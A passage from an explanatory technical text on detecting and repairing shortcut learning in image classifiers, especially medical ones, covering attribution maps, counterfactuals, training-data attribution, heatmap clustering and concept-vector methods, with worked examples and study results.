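score = 2 × lesion + 3 × ruler,

where "lesion" measures from 0 to 1 how irregular the mole looks, and "ruler" is 1 if the photograph contains a ruler and 0 if it doesn't. A photograph with a lesion value of 0.5 and a ruler scores 1 + 3 = 4, and the ruler supplies 3 of the 4 units. If the model answers "malignant" for any score above 1.5, the mole alone would not have been enough.

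A deep network has no single weight for each pixel. The image passes through layers of simple units, or neurons, each of which adds up weighted values from the layer before and typically replaces a negative total with zero. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a way to divide the score anyway. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the whole score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share, or relevance, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

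Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ.

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to j's total (the value of i times the weight of the connection). The sum over k covers every neuron that feeds j. The fractions add up to 1, so no relevance appears or disappears along the way, and the relevances of all the pixels sum to the output:

f(x) = Σᵢ Rᵢ.

A small network can produce the same score as the ruler model. One hidden neuron computes lesion + ruler, another copies the ruler value, and the output is twice the first plus the second. For the photograph above, the hidden neurons have values of 1.5 and 1, so the output is 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4. LRP therefore gives the first neuron a relevance of 3 and the second 1. The lesion supplied a third of the first neuron's value (0.5 out of 1.5), so it receives 1 of that neuron's 3 units and the ruler receives 2. The ruler also receives the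 second neuron's 1 unit, so the final division is again 1 for the lesion and 3 for the ruler.

Real networks also have negative weights, and a negative relevance means that an input counted against the answer. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the divisor is close to zero and the shares become very large. To prevent this, practical versions of LRP often add a small term to the divisor, which makes the sum slightly inexact. Even a correct sum doesn't guarantee that the map is faithful, because dividing the score equally among all the pixels would give the same total.

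Delzer and Bender used LRP on a classifier trained to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities. Every photograph had a watermark in the bottom right corner, and the watermark was usually bolder when the person was smiling. The heatmaps showed that a bold watermark counted strongly towards "smiling", and that in some images the mouth hardly counted at all. In one photograph of an unsmiling person, the mouth correctly counted towards "not smiling", but a bold watermark counted against that label.

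### Gradients and perturbations

The gradient measures how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. In the ruler model, it is 2 for the lesion and 3 for the ruler, and a photograph without a ruler would give the same values. So the gradient describes the model's sensitivity to rulers in general, not how much a ruler added to this score.

Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, gave a network consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient changed much more quickly than the network's score for "barbell". One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many copies of the image with a little random noise added. Another, Integrated Gradients, averages it along a straight path from a reference image x′, such as a black one, to the actual image x:

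Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average gradient for input i along the path).

These relevances sum to f(x) − f(x′), so the result depends on the reference. If the reference has neither a lesion nor a ruler, the ruler in the toy model gets a relevance of 3. If the reference has a ruler but no lesion, the ruler gets 0, because both photographs have one. A developer who chose a typical photograph from a clinic that always uses rulers as the reference would miss the shortcut.

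Perturbation methods change the input and record the effect on the score. The simplest, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time and takes the drop in the score as that patch's relevance. Covering the ruler lowers the toy score from 4 to 1, so its relevance is again 3. Occlusion fails when either of two confounders is enough to produce the same score. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to any photograph with a ruler or pen marks, and 0 to the rest. If a photograph has both, covering either one leaves the score at 1, so both get a relevance of 0. Shapley values avoid this by averaging a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. They would give the ruler and the pen marks 0.5 each, but they need many more runs of the model. Covering a patch with grey can also change the score because the grey looks odd, so some developers fill the patch with generated background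 instead.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME, a widely used perturbation method. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights are the explanation. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so an outside auditor can use it on a commercial product, whereas LRP and gradient methods need access to the network itself. But LIME can only attribute a decision to patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain.

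LIME also works on text, with words in place of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup messages about atheism from those about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The explanation for one message gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. The researchers then removed many such words and trained a second version. Its accuracy was higher on the web pages (69.0%) but lower on the newsgroup test (88.6%), so choosing by test accuracy would have meant keeping the original classifier.

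### Huskies, wolves and snow

An explanation is useful in an audit only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this using a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

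The researchers then showed ten of the model's outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. The model had classified eight of the photographs correctly, but had called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had identified snow or the background as a possible feature.

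| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably caused much of this change, but a second look at the photographs may also have helped some students, and the experiment had no comparison group that looked twice without explanations. The task was also easier than a real audit, because snow occupies a visible region that a patch-based method can highlight and the ten photographs included both of the revealing mistakes. Even so, more than half the students did not mention the snow or background when they saw those mistakes without explanations.

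### Changing the image until the answer changes

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. In the two-hospital example, the purple tint covers the cells, so a heatmap that highlights the cells looks reassuring even if the model responds only to their colour. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, warn that attribution maps can miss a model's dependence on colour, size or position, and can't highlight something that is absent. The sharpness and contrast shortcuts that *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports in COVIDx would also be hard to locate on a heatmap.

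A counterfactual explanation can reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation. The developer chooses a different answer, such as "healthy" for a scan that the model classified as cancerous, and a program makes small changes to the image until the model gives that answer. If the program changed the image's tint but not the cells, the model was relying on the tint.

The altered image has to stay realistic. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and Samek and colleagues explain that many tiny changes can add up to a large effect on the output. A program allowed to change any pixel would usually find a pattern of faint noise that flips the model's answer but that a person can't interpret. This is an adversarial example, which shows that the model is fragile but not which features it uses.

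Most recent methods therefore change the image through a generative model, a network trained to produce images like those in the dataset. Delzer and Bender used one such method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer. At each step, it calculates which changes would move the classifier towards the chosen answer, then passes them through an image generator that keeps the picture plausible. It calculates these changes from a smoother copy of the classifier, because the original's gradients can lead to adversarial changes. It is also designed to alter only one feature in each counterfactual. When a developer wants several counterfactuals for the same photograph, it blocks the changes it has already made, so each new one must alter a different feature.

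When Delzer and Bender changed the smile classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", they got two kinds of counterfactual. In some, the person's mouth now smiled, as it would if the classifier had learned the task. In others, the mouth stayed the same and the watermark became bolder, so a person looking at them can tell that the classifier must be using the watermark. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports a similar case, in which a hair-colour classifier's training photographs had a copyright tag, and the counterfactual for a blond person removed the tag and left the hair blond. Developers can also use such images for retraining.

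It isn't always obvious whether the altered feature is legitimate. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), counterfactuals suggested that another smile classifier responded to high cheekbones and red cheeks. Smiling raises the cheeks, so some of this could be reasonable. But the researchers found that red make-up on the cheeks also increased the classifier's confidence, even though make-up doesn't indicate a smile. A physical test like this is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the image generator.

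The generator learns from the same biased data as the classifier, so it may change the mouth and the watermark together, making it unclear which change affected the classifier's decision. Bender, Delzer and colleagues chose the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer partly because other methods tend to do this. When both features have changed, the developer can undo one change at a time and rerun the classifier.

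### Markers outside the lungs

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* used attribution maps and generated images together, then tested what they suggested. Its main dataset copied the design of earlier studies, combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The model's AUC was 0.992 on held-out X-rays from the same sources but 0.76 on X-rays from a region of Spain, a loss of about half its advantage over guessing. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, gives a fuller account.

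The researchers made the attribution maps with Expected Gradients, a form of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side. These markers differed in style between the positive and negative sources. In one COVID-19 X-ray, the map highlighted the bottom corners of the image most strongly, and in another only the diaphragm stood out.

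The researchers also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the density of the lungs, as real disease would, but they often also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. Because the generators learned from the X-rays and not from the diagnostic model, their changes showed differences that a model could use, but not whether this model used them. However, the diagnostic model's predictions reliably changed on the altered X-rays, which suggests that those differences included most of what it used.

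To test particular features, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. The table converts the model's scores into probabilities of COVID-19.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray, with the marker from a positive one | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Positive X-ray, with the marker from a negative one | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative X-ray, with the shoulders moved to the top corners | 0.001% | 0.8% |

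As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches the same size as the markers. None lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's score more. Repeating the edits on a random sample of X-rays confirmed that the model used both features throughout the dataset.

The marker alone moved the model's prediction for the negative X-ray from near certainty to an even chance. The model still classified the positive X-ray as positive after the swap, so the marker can't have been its only evidence. Consistent with this, when the researchers cropped the X-rays to the central 75% to remove the markers and retrained the model, its performance on the external X-rays did not improve, probably because it had other shortcuts available.

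The shoulders illustrate the problem with absent features. They tended to reach the top of the image in positive X-rays and sit slightly lower in negative ones. The maps highlighted the shoulders in the positive X-rays but not in the negative ones, even though their absence from the top corners was also a clue. The researchers had to compare maps from both classes to guess what the model was using, then move the shoulders in the images to check.

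### Tracing an output to the training data

Training-data attribution estimates how each training example affected a particular output. The most direct way would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see how the output changes, but for the 1,000 scans that would mean training 1,000 models. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. For a training example z and a test example t,

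influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the model's error on an example with respect to the weights, and H describes how the average training error curves as the weights change. A positive value means that giving z more weight in training would increase the error on t, so z is harmful to that output. A negative value means that z is helpful. For a network with ten million weights, H has a hundred trillion entries, so in practice the methods approximate it.

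*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) tested influence functions on models trained with some deliberately wrong labels. For one misclassified handwritten digit, all ten of the most harmful training images had wrong labels. For one misclassified chest X-ray, only three of the ten did, and the harmful images included some with odd patterns or artefacts. The method can therefore give a reviewer a short list of suspicious images, but someone who can read an X-ray has to work out what is wrong with each.

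A confounded dataset should produce a different pattern. If the tint-based model missed a cancer at hospital A, the most harmful training examples would probably be healthy scans from hospital A, all with correct labels. These scans would have the same tint as the missed cancer, and a reviewer who compared them side by side might notice it.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also highlights which regions of the influential training images mattered to a decision. In one experiment, the researchers put a patch on a growing proportion of the dog photographs in a training set, then tested the model on photographs of ships with the same patch. As the proportion rose, accuracy on the patched ships fell, and more of the highlighted area in the training images lay inside the patch.

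Developers can also calculate a training example's self-influence, which is how much training on the example changes the model's prediction for that same example. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that mislabelled examples often have high self-influence, because the model has to adjust to fit them with little help from the other data. Researchers usually test this by corrupting some labels and checking whether those examples have the highest self-influence. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) ran this test with 10% of the labels corrupted.

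Using this ranking to clean data automatically is risky. In the 1,000 scans, the 20 exceptions (healthy patients at hospital B and cancer patients at hospital A) are also hard for a tint-based model to fit, so they would probably rank high. Their labels are correct, and they are the only examples that contradict the shortcut. A developer who deleted them as errors would make the correlation between hospital and diagnosis perfect.

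### Matching the method to the suspicion

| Suspected problem | Where to start | Sign of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| An object with its own place in the image, such as a ruler or watermark | Attribution map | High relevance outside the lesion or organ |
| Colour, brightness, size or position | Counterfactual | The answer changes but the medical features do not |
| The absence of something | Counterfactual | Adding it changes the answer |
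| Wrong labels or a confounded source | Training-data attribution | Harmful examples have wrong labels or share an irrelevant feature |
| Any feature that is easy to edit | Manual swap, with random edits as a control | The swap changes the score far more than random edits do |

If the developer has no particular suspicion, a heatmap is an easy first step. It is best to check anything it highlights with a counterfactual or a manual edit, because a model can use the right region in the wrong way.

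### Why one good explanation proves little

If a faithful explanation shows a model using a watermark, the model has a shortcut. An explanation that shows no shortcut is much weaker evidence that the model has none, because many inputs don't contain the confounder. When a photograph has no ruler, the toy model's score comes entirely from the lesion, so the heatmap would show no sign of the shortcut.

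Suppose one photograph in ten contains a ruler. The chance that three randomly chosen photographs all lack one is 0.9³, or 73%. A developer would need to view 29 photographs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one ruler, or 299 if only one in a hundred contained one. These figures hold only if the explanation always reveals the ruler when it is there and the developer always notices it.

DeGrave and colleagues found that several groups that built COVID-19 models had published attribution maps for only one to three X-rays and reported no shortcuts. The study that introduced COVID-Net, one of these models, showed three. When DeGrave and colleagues trained the same type of network on similar data, it too did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. They could not tell whether more images would have exposed the problem in the original study or whether its explanation method had missed it.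 Joseph Janizek, who led the work with DeGrave, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that "problems only become clear once you look at many images." Checking many images by hand is slow, so researchers also use methods that cluster thousands of heatmaps or measure a model's response to a concept vector.

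## Searching a whole dataset for shortcuts

A developer can survey a whole dataset by computing a heatmap for every example and having a program cluster similar heatmaps. A person then looks at a handful of clusters instead of thousands of images. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy).

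### Clustering heatmaps

SpRAy works best on one class at a time, because heatmaps from several classes tend to cluster by class. The program computes an LRP heatmap for each image and shrinks all the heatmaps to the same small size. It then builds a graph in which each heatmap is a point and the links between points have weights. Delzer and Bender give one common formula for the weight,

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

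where ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between heatmaps i and j, and σ controls how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. Identical heatmaps have a weight of 1 and very different ones a weight near 0. The program may keep only the links between each heatmap and its nearest neighbours.

The next step uses the matrix

L = I − D⁻¹S,

where S contains all the weights, D contains each heatmap's total weight on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per heatmap, that L only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give similar numbers to heatmaps with strong links between them.

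Suppose two heatmaps highlight a tag in the corner of the photograph and two others highlight a horse. The weight between two heatmaps is 1 if they belong to the same pair and 0.1 otherwise. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The first eigenvector gives every heatmap the same number, so it doesn't separate them. The second is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the tags from the horses. The large jump after the second eigenvalue indicates that there are two clusters. With thousands of heatmaps, the program takes the first few eigenvectors, represents each heatmap by its entries in them, and runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on those entries. An expert then looks at images from each cluster and names what the model seems to be using.

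Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One of their models was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises local image features statistically. SpRAy sorted the model's heatmaps for horse photographs into four clusters. The model responded to the horse and rider in one cluster, and to hurdles and other signs of riding in another. In the other two, it responded to a copyright tag; one of these clusters contained upright photographs and the other wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

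The researchers confirmed this by editing photographs. Removing the tag greatly reduced the model's output for "horse", and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the model's answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a deep network trained for the same task.

Individual heatmaps had already exposed the tag in the horse images, so those images were a test of SpRAy on a known problem. In the aeroplane images, SpRAy found a problem that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The deep network accepts only square images, so they had padded the edges of the photographs, and the padding beside aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. SpRAy identified the network's use of this padding as a distinct strategy, and changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output.

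### Concept vectors and bias scores

Clustering can reveal that a model uses rulers, but some images with rulers may end up in other clusters. A concept vector helps to find these images. At any layer of a network, an image produces one activation per neuron, and these activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The developer collects images with and without rulers and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of points. The classifier's weights form the concept vector, h. Delzer and Bender advise taking both sets of images from the same class, because otherwise the vector also captures the difference between the classes.

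The bias score of any other image x is its activation a(x) projected onto this vector:

s(x) = h · a(x) = h₁a₁(x) + h₂a₂(x) + …

A high score suggests that the image contains a ruler. Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Glare on the skin raises both neurons' activations by 2, and a ruler raises only the first, by 1.

| Photograph | Activations | Score with h = (1, −1) | Score with h = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
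| No ruler, no glare | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| No ruler, glare | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Ruler, no glare | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Ruler, glare | (3, 2) | 1 | 3 |

A classifier that separates the photographs with rulers as widely as possible from those without has weights in the direction (1, −1). The second neuron cancels out the glare, so the score depends only on the ruler. Using the first neuron alone, h = (1, 0), would rank a photograph with glare and no ruler above one with a ruler and no glare.

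However, (1, −1) is the wrong direction for removing the ruler's effect. A ruler moves the activations by (1, 0), so subtracting (1, 0) from the last photograph gives (2, 2), which is what the model would compute without the ruler. Moving it along (1, −1) until the score is 0 gives (2.5, 2.5), which matches none of the photographs. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using one kind of concept vector, the classifier weights, to find images and another, the "pattern" vector, to make repairs. The pattern vector is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, here (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0).

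### The Reveal2Revise workflow

Pahde and colleagues combine clustering and concept vectors in a workflow called Reveal2Revise. The developer reveals a shortcut, models it with a concept vector, uses the vector to find and label affected examples, locates the confounder within them, revises the model and evaluates it again. They tested the workflow on four medical datasets. They studied confounders that were already there and also inserted one of their own into each dataset, so that they would know the right answer.

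| Dataset | Examples | Existing confounders studied | Inserted confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | 25,331 | Rulers, band-aids, skin markers, reflections | Black microscope circle in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir (digestive tract) | 10,662 | Insertion tubes | Timestamp in 10% of images showing disease |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 28,878 | Pacemakers | Extra brightness in 10% of X-rays showing an enlarged heart |
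| PTB-XL (heart recordings) | 21,837 | None | A second of constant signal in 50% of recordings showing thickened heart muscle |

No single way of clustering revealed every shortcut. SpRAy on ordinary heatmaps grouped melanoma images that contained a microscope circle, because the circle is always in the same place. Rulers can appear anywhere, so their heatmaps were scattered among the others. The ruler images formed a cluster only when the researchers used LRP scores from a deeper layer, where each score belongs to a neuron instead of a pixel. The researchers also clustered the neurons by how the model used them, and found some that responded to rulers and others that responded to a bluish tint. Clustering the images worked well for detecting the brightness shortcut in the chest X-rays, but the neurons involved were hard to interpret.

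A common confounder may not look unusual. The constant signal was in half the recordings of thickened heart muscle, and those recordings formed a cluster that did not stand out. A related method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations, describes the typical strategies for a class instead of looking for outliers. One strategy it identified relied on the constant signal and covered half the test recordings. Conversely, an unusual cluster may reflect a rare but valid sign of disease, so a clinician has to decide whether it is a confounder.

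Once the researchers had a few affected images, they could fit a concept vector and rank the remaining images by bias score. In the full procedure, a person checks the highest-scoring unlabelled images and corrects their labels, and the program fits the vector again. This continues until the labels stop changing.

The researchers measured the quality of the ranking by average precision. To calculate it, one goes down the ranking and, at every image that really contains the confounder, notes what share of the images so far contain it. The mean of these shares is the average precision, and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for one layer of ResNet50, a standard image network:

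| Confounder | Concept vector | Best single neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Microscope circle | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The score depends heavily on the choice of layer. In another network, VGG16, the concept vector for pacemakers scored 0.87 at the tenth convolutional layer but only 0.16 at the fourth. Single neurons occasionally scored higher than vectors. In the last block of ResNet50, the best neuron for pacemakers scored 0.95 and the vector 0.77. Some apparent errors in the rankings were due to missing labels, because high-scoring images not labeled "ruler" or "pacemaker" did contain the object.

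To locate the confounder in an image, the researchers made a heatmap of the bias score instead of the model's output. At the best layer, 74% of the relevance for the timestamp fell inside its true area. For the microscope circle, the overlap between the marked area and the true area was at most 16% of their combined area, because the networks responded only to the circle's edge. A mask made from such a heatmap would leave most of the circle uncovered.

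The researchers then repaired the models. One repair continued training with a penalty on sensitivity to the concept vector. To evaluate this repair, they added the confounder to test images from every class, so that it no longer indicated the class. The table shows accuracy on these images before and after the repair.

| Network | Skin lesions | Digestive tract | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
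| VGG16 | 25% → 64% | 67% → 95% | 53% → 82% |
| ResNet50 | 28% → 76% | 62% → 96% | 44% → 79% |
| Vision transformer | 27% → 31% | 42% → 42% | 25% → 31% |

Accuracy on images without the inserted confounder changed by at most 3 points. For the heart recordings, the same repair cut false alarms for thickened heart muscle from 43% to 9% when the constant signal was present.

The repair worked well on VGG16 and ResNet50, which build up an image from local patterns, but barely helped the vision transformer, which compares patches from across the whole image. Yet the transformer's measured sensitivity to the concept vector fell to 0.00 on all three datasets, so the vector evidently did not capture every way the confounder affected the output. A developer who checked the repair only with that vector would have concluded that the shortcut was gone. Another repair, which used exact masks of the confounder,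 raised the transformer's accuracy to 59% on skin lesions and 54% on the digestive tract.

All these repairs targeted inserted confounders, which are uniform and easy to label. Real rulers and pacemakers vary more, so repairing a model that relies on them may well be harder.

### Reducing the expert's work

Looking through clusters and correcting labels takes up the time of specialists, so researchers have tried to automate parts of it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, give each neuron a spurious score. For each of 50 training images, they make a heatmap of the regions that activate the neuron and calculate

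(highlighted area inside the confounder) / (total highlighted area).

The neuron's score is the average of these fractions. Computing it requires a mask showing where the confounder is in each image, so this method can't discover a confounder nobody knows about.

The scores also did little to help with repair. Le and colleagues trained a network on skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign ones, and its worst-group accuracy was 37%. Disconnecting the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised this to only 40%. Many of the remaining neurons responded to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others. Retraining just the final layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71%, but the average spurious score only fell from 0.40 to 0.39. So the score indicates where a neuron responds, but not how much the output depends on that neuron. Le and colleagues found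 no clear set of neurons devoted to the confounder in vision transformers.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the concepts that a single neuron mixes together. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. In the two-neuron example, it would ideally learn one feature for rulers and another for glare. Pahde and colleagues suggest this approach but leave it to future work. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, which doesn't ensure that a feature corresponds to anything a clinician would recognise. Somebody would still have to work out what each feature represents and decide whether the model should use it.

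Another approach gives part of the expert's job to a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (CVPR 2026), Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues have experts write a short description of how to recognise each class. The researchers then select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, because shortcuts tend to produce confident answers. A program divides each image's heatmap into regions that raised the classifier's score. The vision-language model describes what each region contains and whether it matters for the diagnosis, and a second step converts this description into a yes or no. The regions marked irrelevant become a mask for retraining the classifier.

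In one test, 50% of the X-rays of healthy knees had a hospital tag, but only 2.5% of the X-rays of arthritic knees did. Among X-rays selected for the model's confident answers, 56% had a tag, compared with 25% in a random sample.

| Vision-language model | Flagged regions that contained part of a tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
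| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

The middle column doesn't count tags that the vision-language model failed to flag. The difference in gain between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is smaller than the variation between training runs. Still, GPT-4o mini made many more mistakes, so the quality of the vision-language model matters.

Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with a background in data science to check GPT-4o's work. The participants agreed with its choice of irrelevant regions in 88% of cases and with its written reasoning in 87%. But a correct answer doesn't always identify the shortcut. On skin images, GPT-4o marked everything outside the lesion as irrelevant, whether or not there was a bandage. That was enough to improve the classifier, but a developer couldn't tell from this that bandages were the problem.

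### Rare, diffuse and entangled confounders

| Method | What people must supply | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy on heatmaps | A name for each cluster, and a decision on whether it is legitimate | Confounders that move around or cover the whole image |
| SpRAy on deeper layers | The same, plus a choice of layer | Confounders in very few images |
| Concept vectors | Examples with and without a suspected confounder | Confounders that nobody suspects |
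| Neuron spurious scores | A mask of the confounder in each image | Confounders spread over many neurons |
| Vision-language model | A description of each class | Confounders that overlap the lesion or organ |

Most of these methods work poorly on rare groups. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy works poorly when group sizes are very unequal, and the 1,000 scans suggest one reason. Only ten of the 500 healthy scans come from hospital B. If the graph links each heatmap to its 20 nearest neighbours, a heatmap from hospital B has at most nine neighbours from its own hospital and at least 11 from the other, so the ten scans are unlikely to form a separate cluster. Using fewer neighbours would help, but it could also split the large group into many meaningless clusters.

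Concept vectors have a different problem with small samples. A layer often has hundreds of neurons, and with more neurons than images, a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets, even sets chosen at random. The fact that a vector perfectly separates ten images with a ruler from ten without one is therefore no evidence that it represents rulers. The developer has to test the vector on images that weren't used to fit it.

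Clustering at a deeper layer may group together scans that share a diffuse confounder, such as the purple tint, but a person still has to notice the colour in the cluster. Comparing the clusters' average colour and brightness is an easy additional check.

Some shortcuts are entangled with legitimate concepts, meaning that the network uses some of the same neurons for both. In skin images, for example, the activations for a lesion's colour may overlap with those for natural skin tone. Le and colleagues removed the part of their network that responded to coloured patches. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, so that part had also helped to recognise cancer. Pahde and colleagues found a larger drop with VGG16 on skin lesions. When they removed the activations along the concept vector for the microscope circle from every image, accuracy on ordinary images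 fell from 85% to 42%.

### Shortcuts inherited from other models

A shortcut can also come from the pre-trained network a developer builds on. Many such networks are foundation models, which learn from broad collections of data, usually without labels for any particular task. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied PubMedCLIP, which learned from medical images and their captions. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on its internal representation of chest X-rays. The negative X-rays came mostly from the NIH, while all the positive ones and some negative ones came from a mixed public collection.

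The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It was right about every NIH X-ray in the test set, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the 25 negative X-rays from the mixed collection. That figure is imprecise because the sample is so small, but a false-alarm rate close to it would make the classifier useless for diagnosis.

To find the cause, the researchers examined PubMedCLIP itself. It has no diagnosis to explain, so they explained similarity instead. A foundation model represents each image as a list of numbers, and the similarity of images x and x′ is the product

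Φ(x) · Φ(x′) = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′),

where Φₖ(x) is the k-th number for image x. A method called BiLRP makes an LRP heatmap for each of these numbers in both images and combines them, which shows the pairs of regions that make the images similar. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the similarity came from text printed on both images. The researchers needed neither diagnostic labels nor a record of where each X-ray came from to see this.

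General-purpose models had similar problems. CLIP, trained to match images with captions, responded to a logo in the corner of photographs of garbage trucks. A truck classifier built on CLIP was 85.0% accurate, but only 80.5% when the researchers put the logo on every photograph. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, responded to people in photographs of fish. On a balanced set of photographs that all contained people, the accuracy of fish classifiers fell by 3.6 points when built on SimCLR and 7.5 points when built on BarlowTwins. The accuracy of a network trained on labels fell by 2 points.

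Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training task than to the data. Text and faces help CLIP match a photograph with its caption. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the centre is often enough to do this. If this is right, collecting more photographs would not solve the problem.

The researchers also studied anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal products look like and flags anything different. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every detector it tested was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a detector that compares each image with images of defect-free products. Its heatmaps covered the defects but also some of the background, where it was responding to fine pixel-level noise. When the researchers switched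 to a better method of shrinking the images, which removes this noise, the detector missed 26% of defects instead of 4%. In a factory, an improvement in image quality could therefore let many more faulty products through.

Fixing the original model can help every classifier built on it. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, and accuracy on the trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. For the anomaly detector, blurring the images slightly before analysis restored most of the lost performance. Developers without access to the internals of a foundation model can't make repairs like the one to CLIP, so they have to check each classifier they build for inherited shortcuts.

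## Checking that the explanation is right

An explanation is a hypothesis about what a model uses, and it can be wrong even when it looks clear. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates English into Spanish, where "doctor" takes a masculine or a feminine form. Suppose that in the available sentences every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would be a shortcut, or to men, which would be correct. Both explanations fit every available sentence, so the researcher needs new sentences, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor, to find out which is right.

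### Changing one feature and holding the rest fixed

A developer can create such examples deliberately by adding, removing or swapping the suspected feature and leaving everything else alone. For one input, the effect of the feature is

effect = f(x with the feature) − f(x without it),

where f is the model's output. In the earlier toy model, a ruler adds 3 to the score of every photograph. In a deep network the effect varies from image to image, so the developer averages it over many pairs. Both images in a pair show the same mole, so differences between moles can't explain the result. Comparing photographs that happen to have rulers with photographs that don't would be weaker evidence, because doctors may place rulers beside the more worrying moles.

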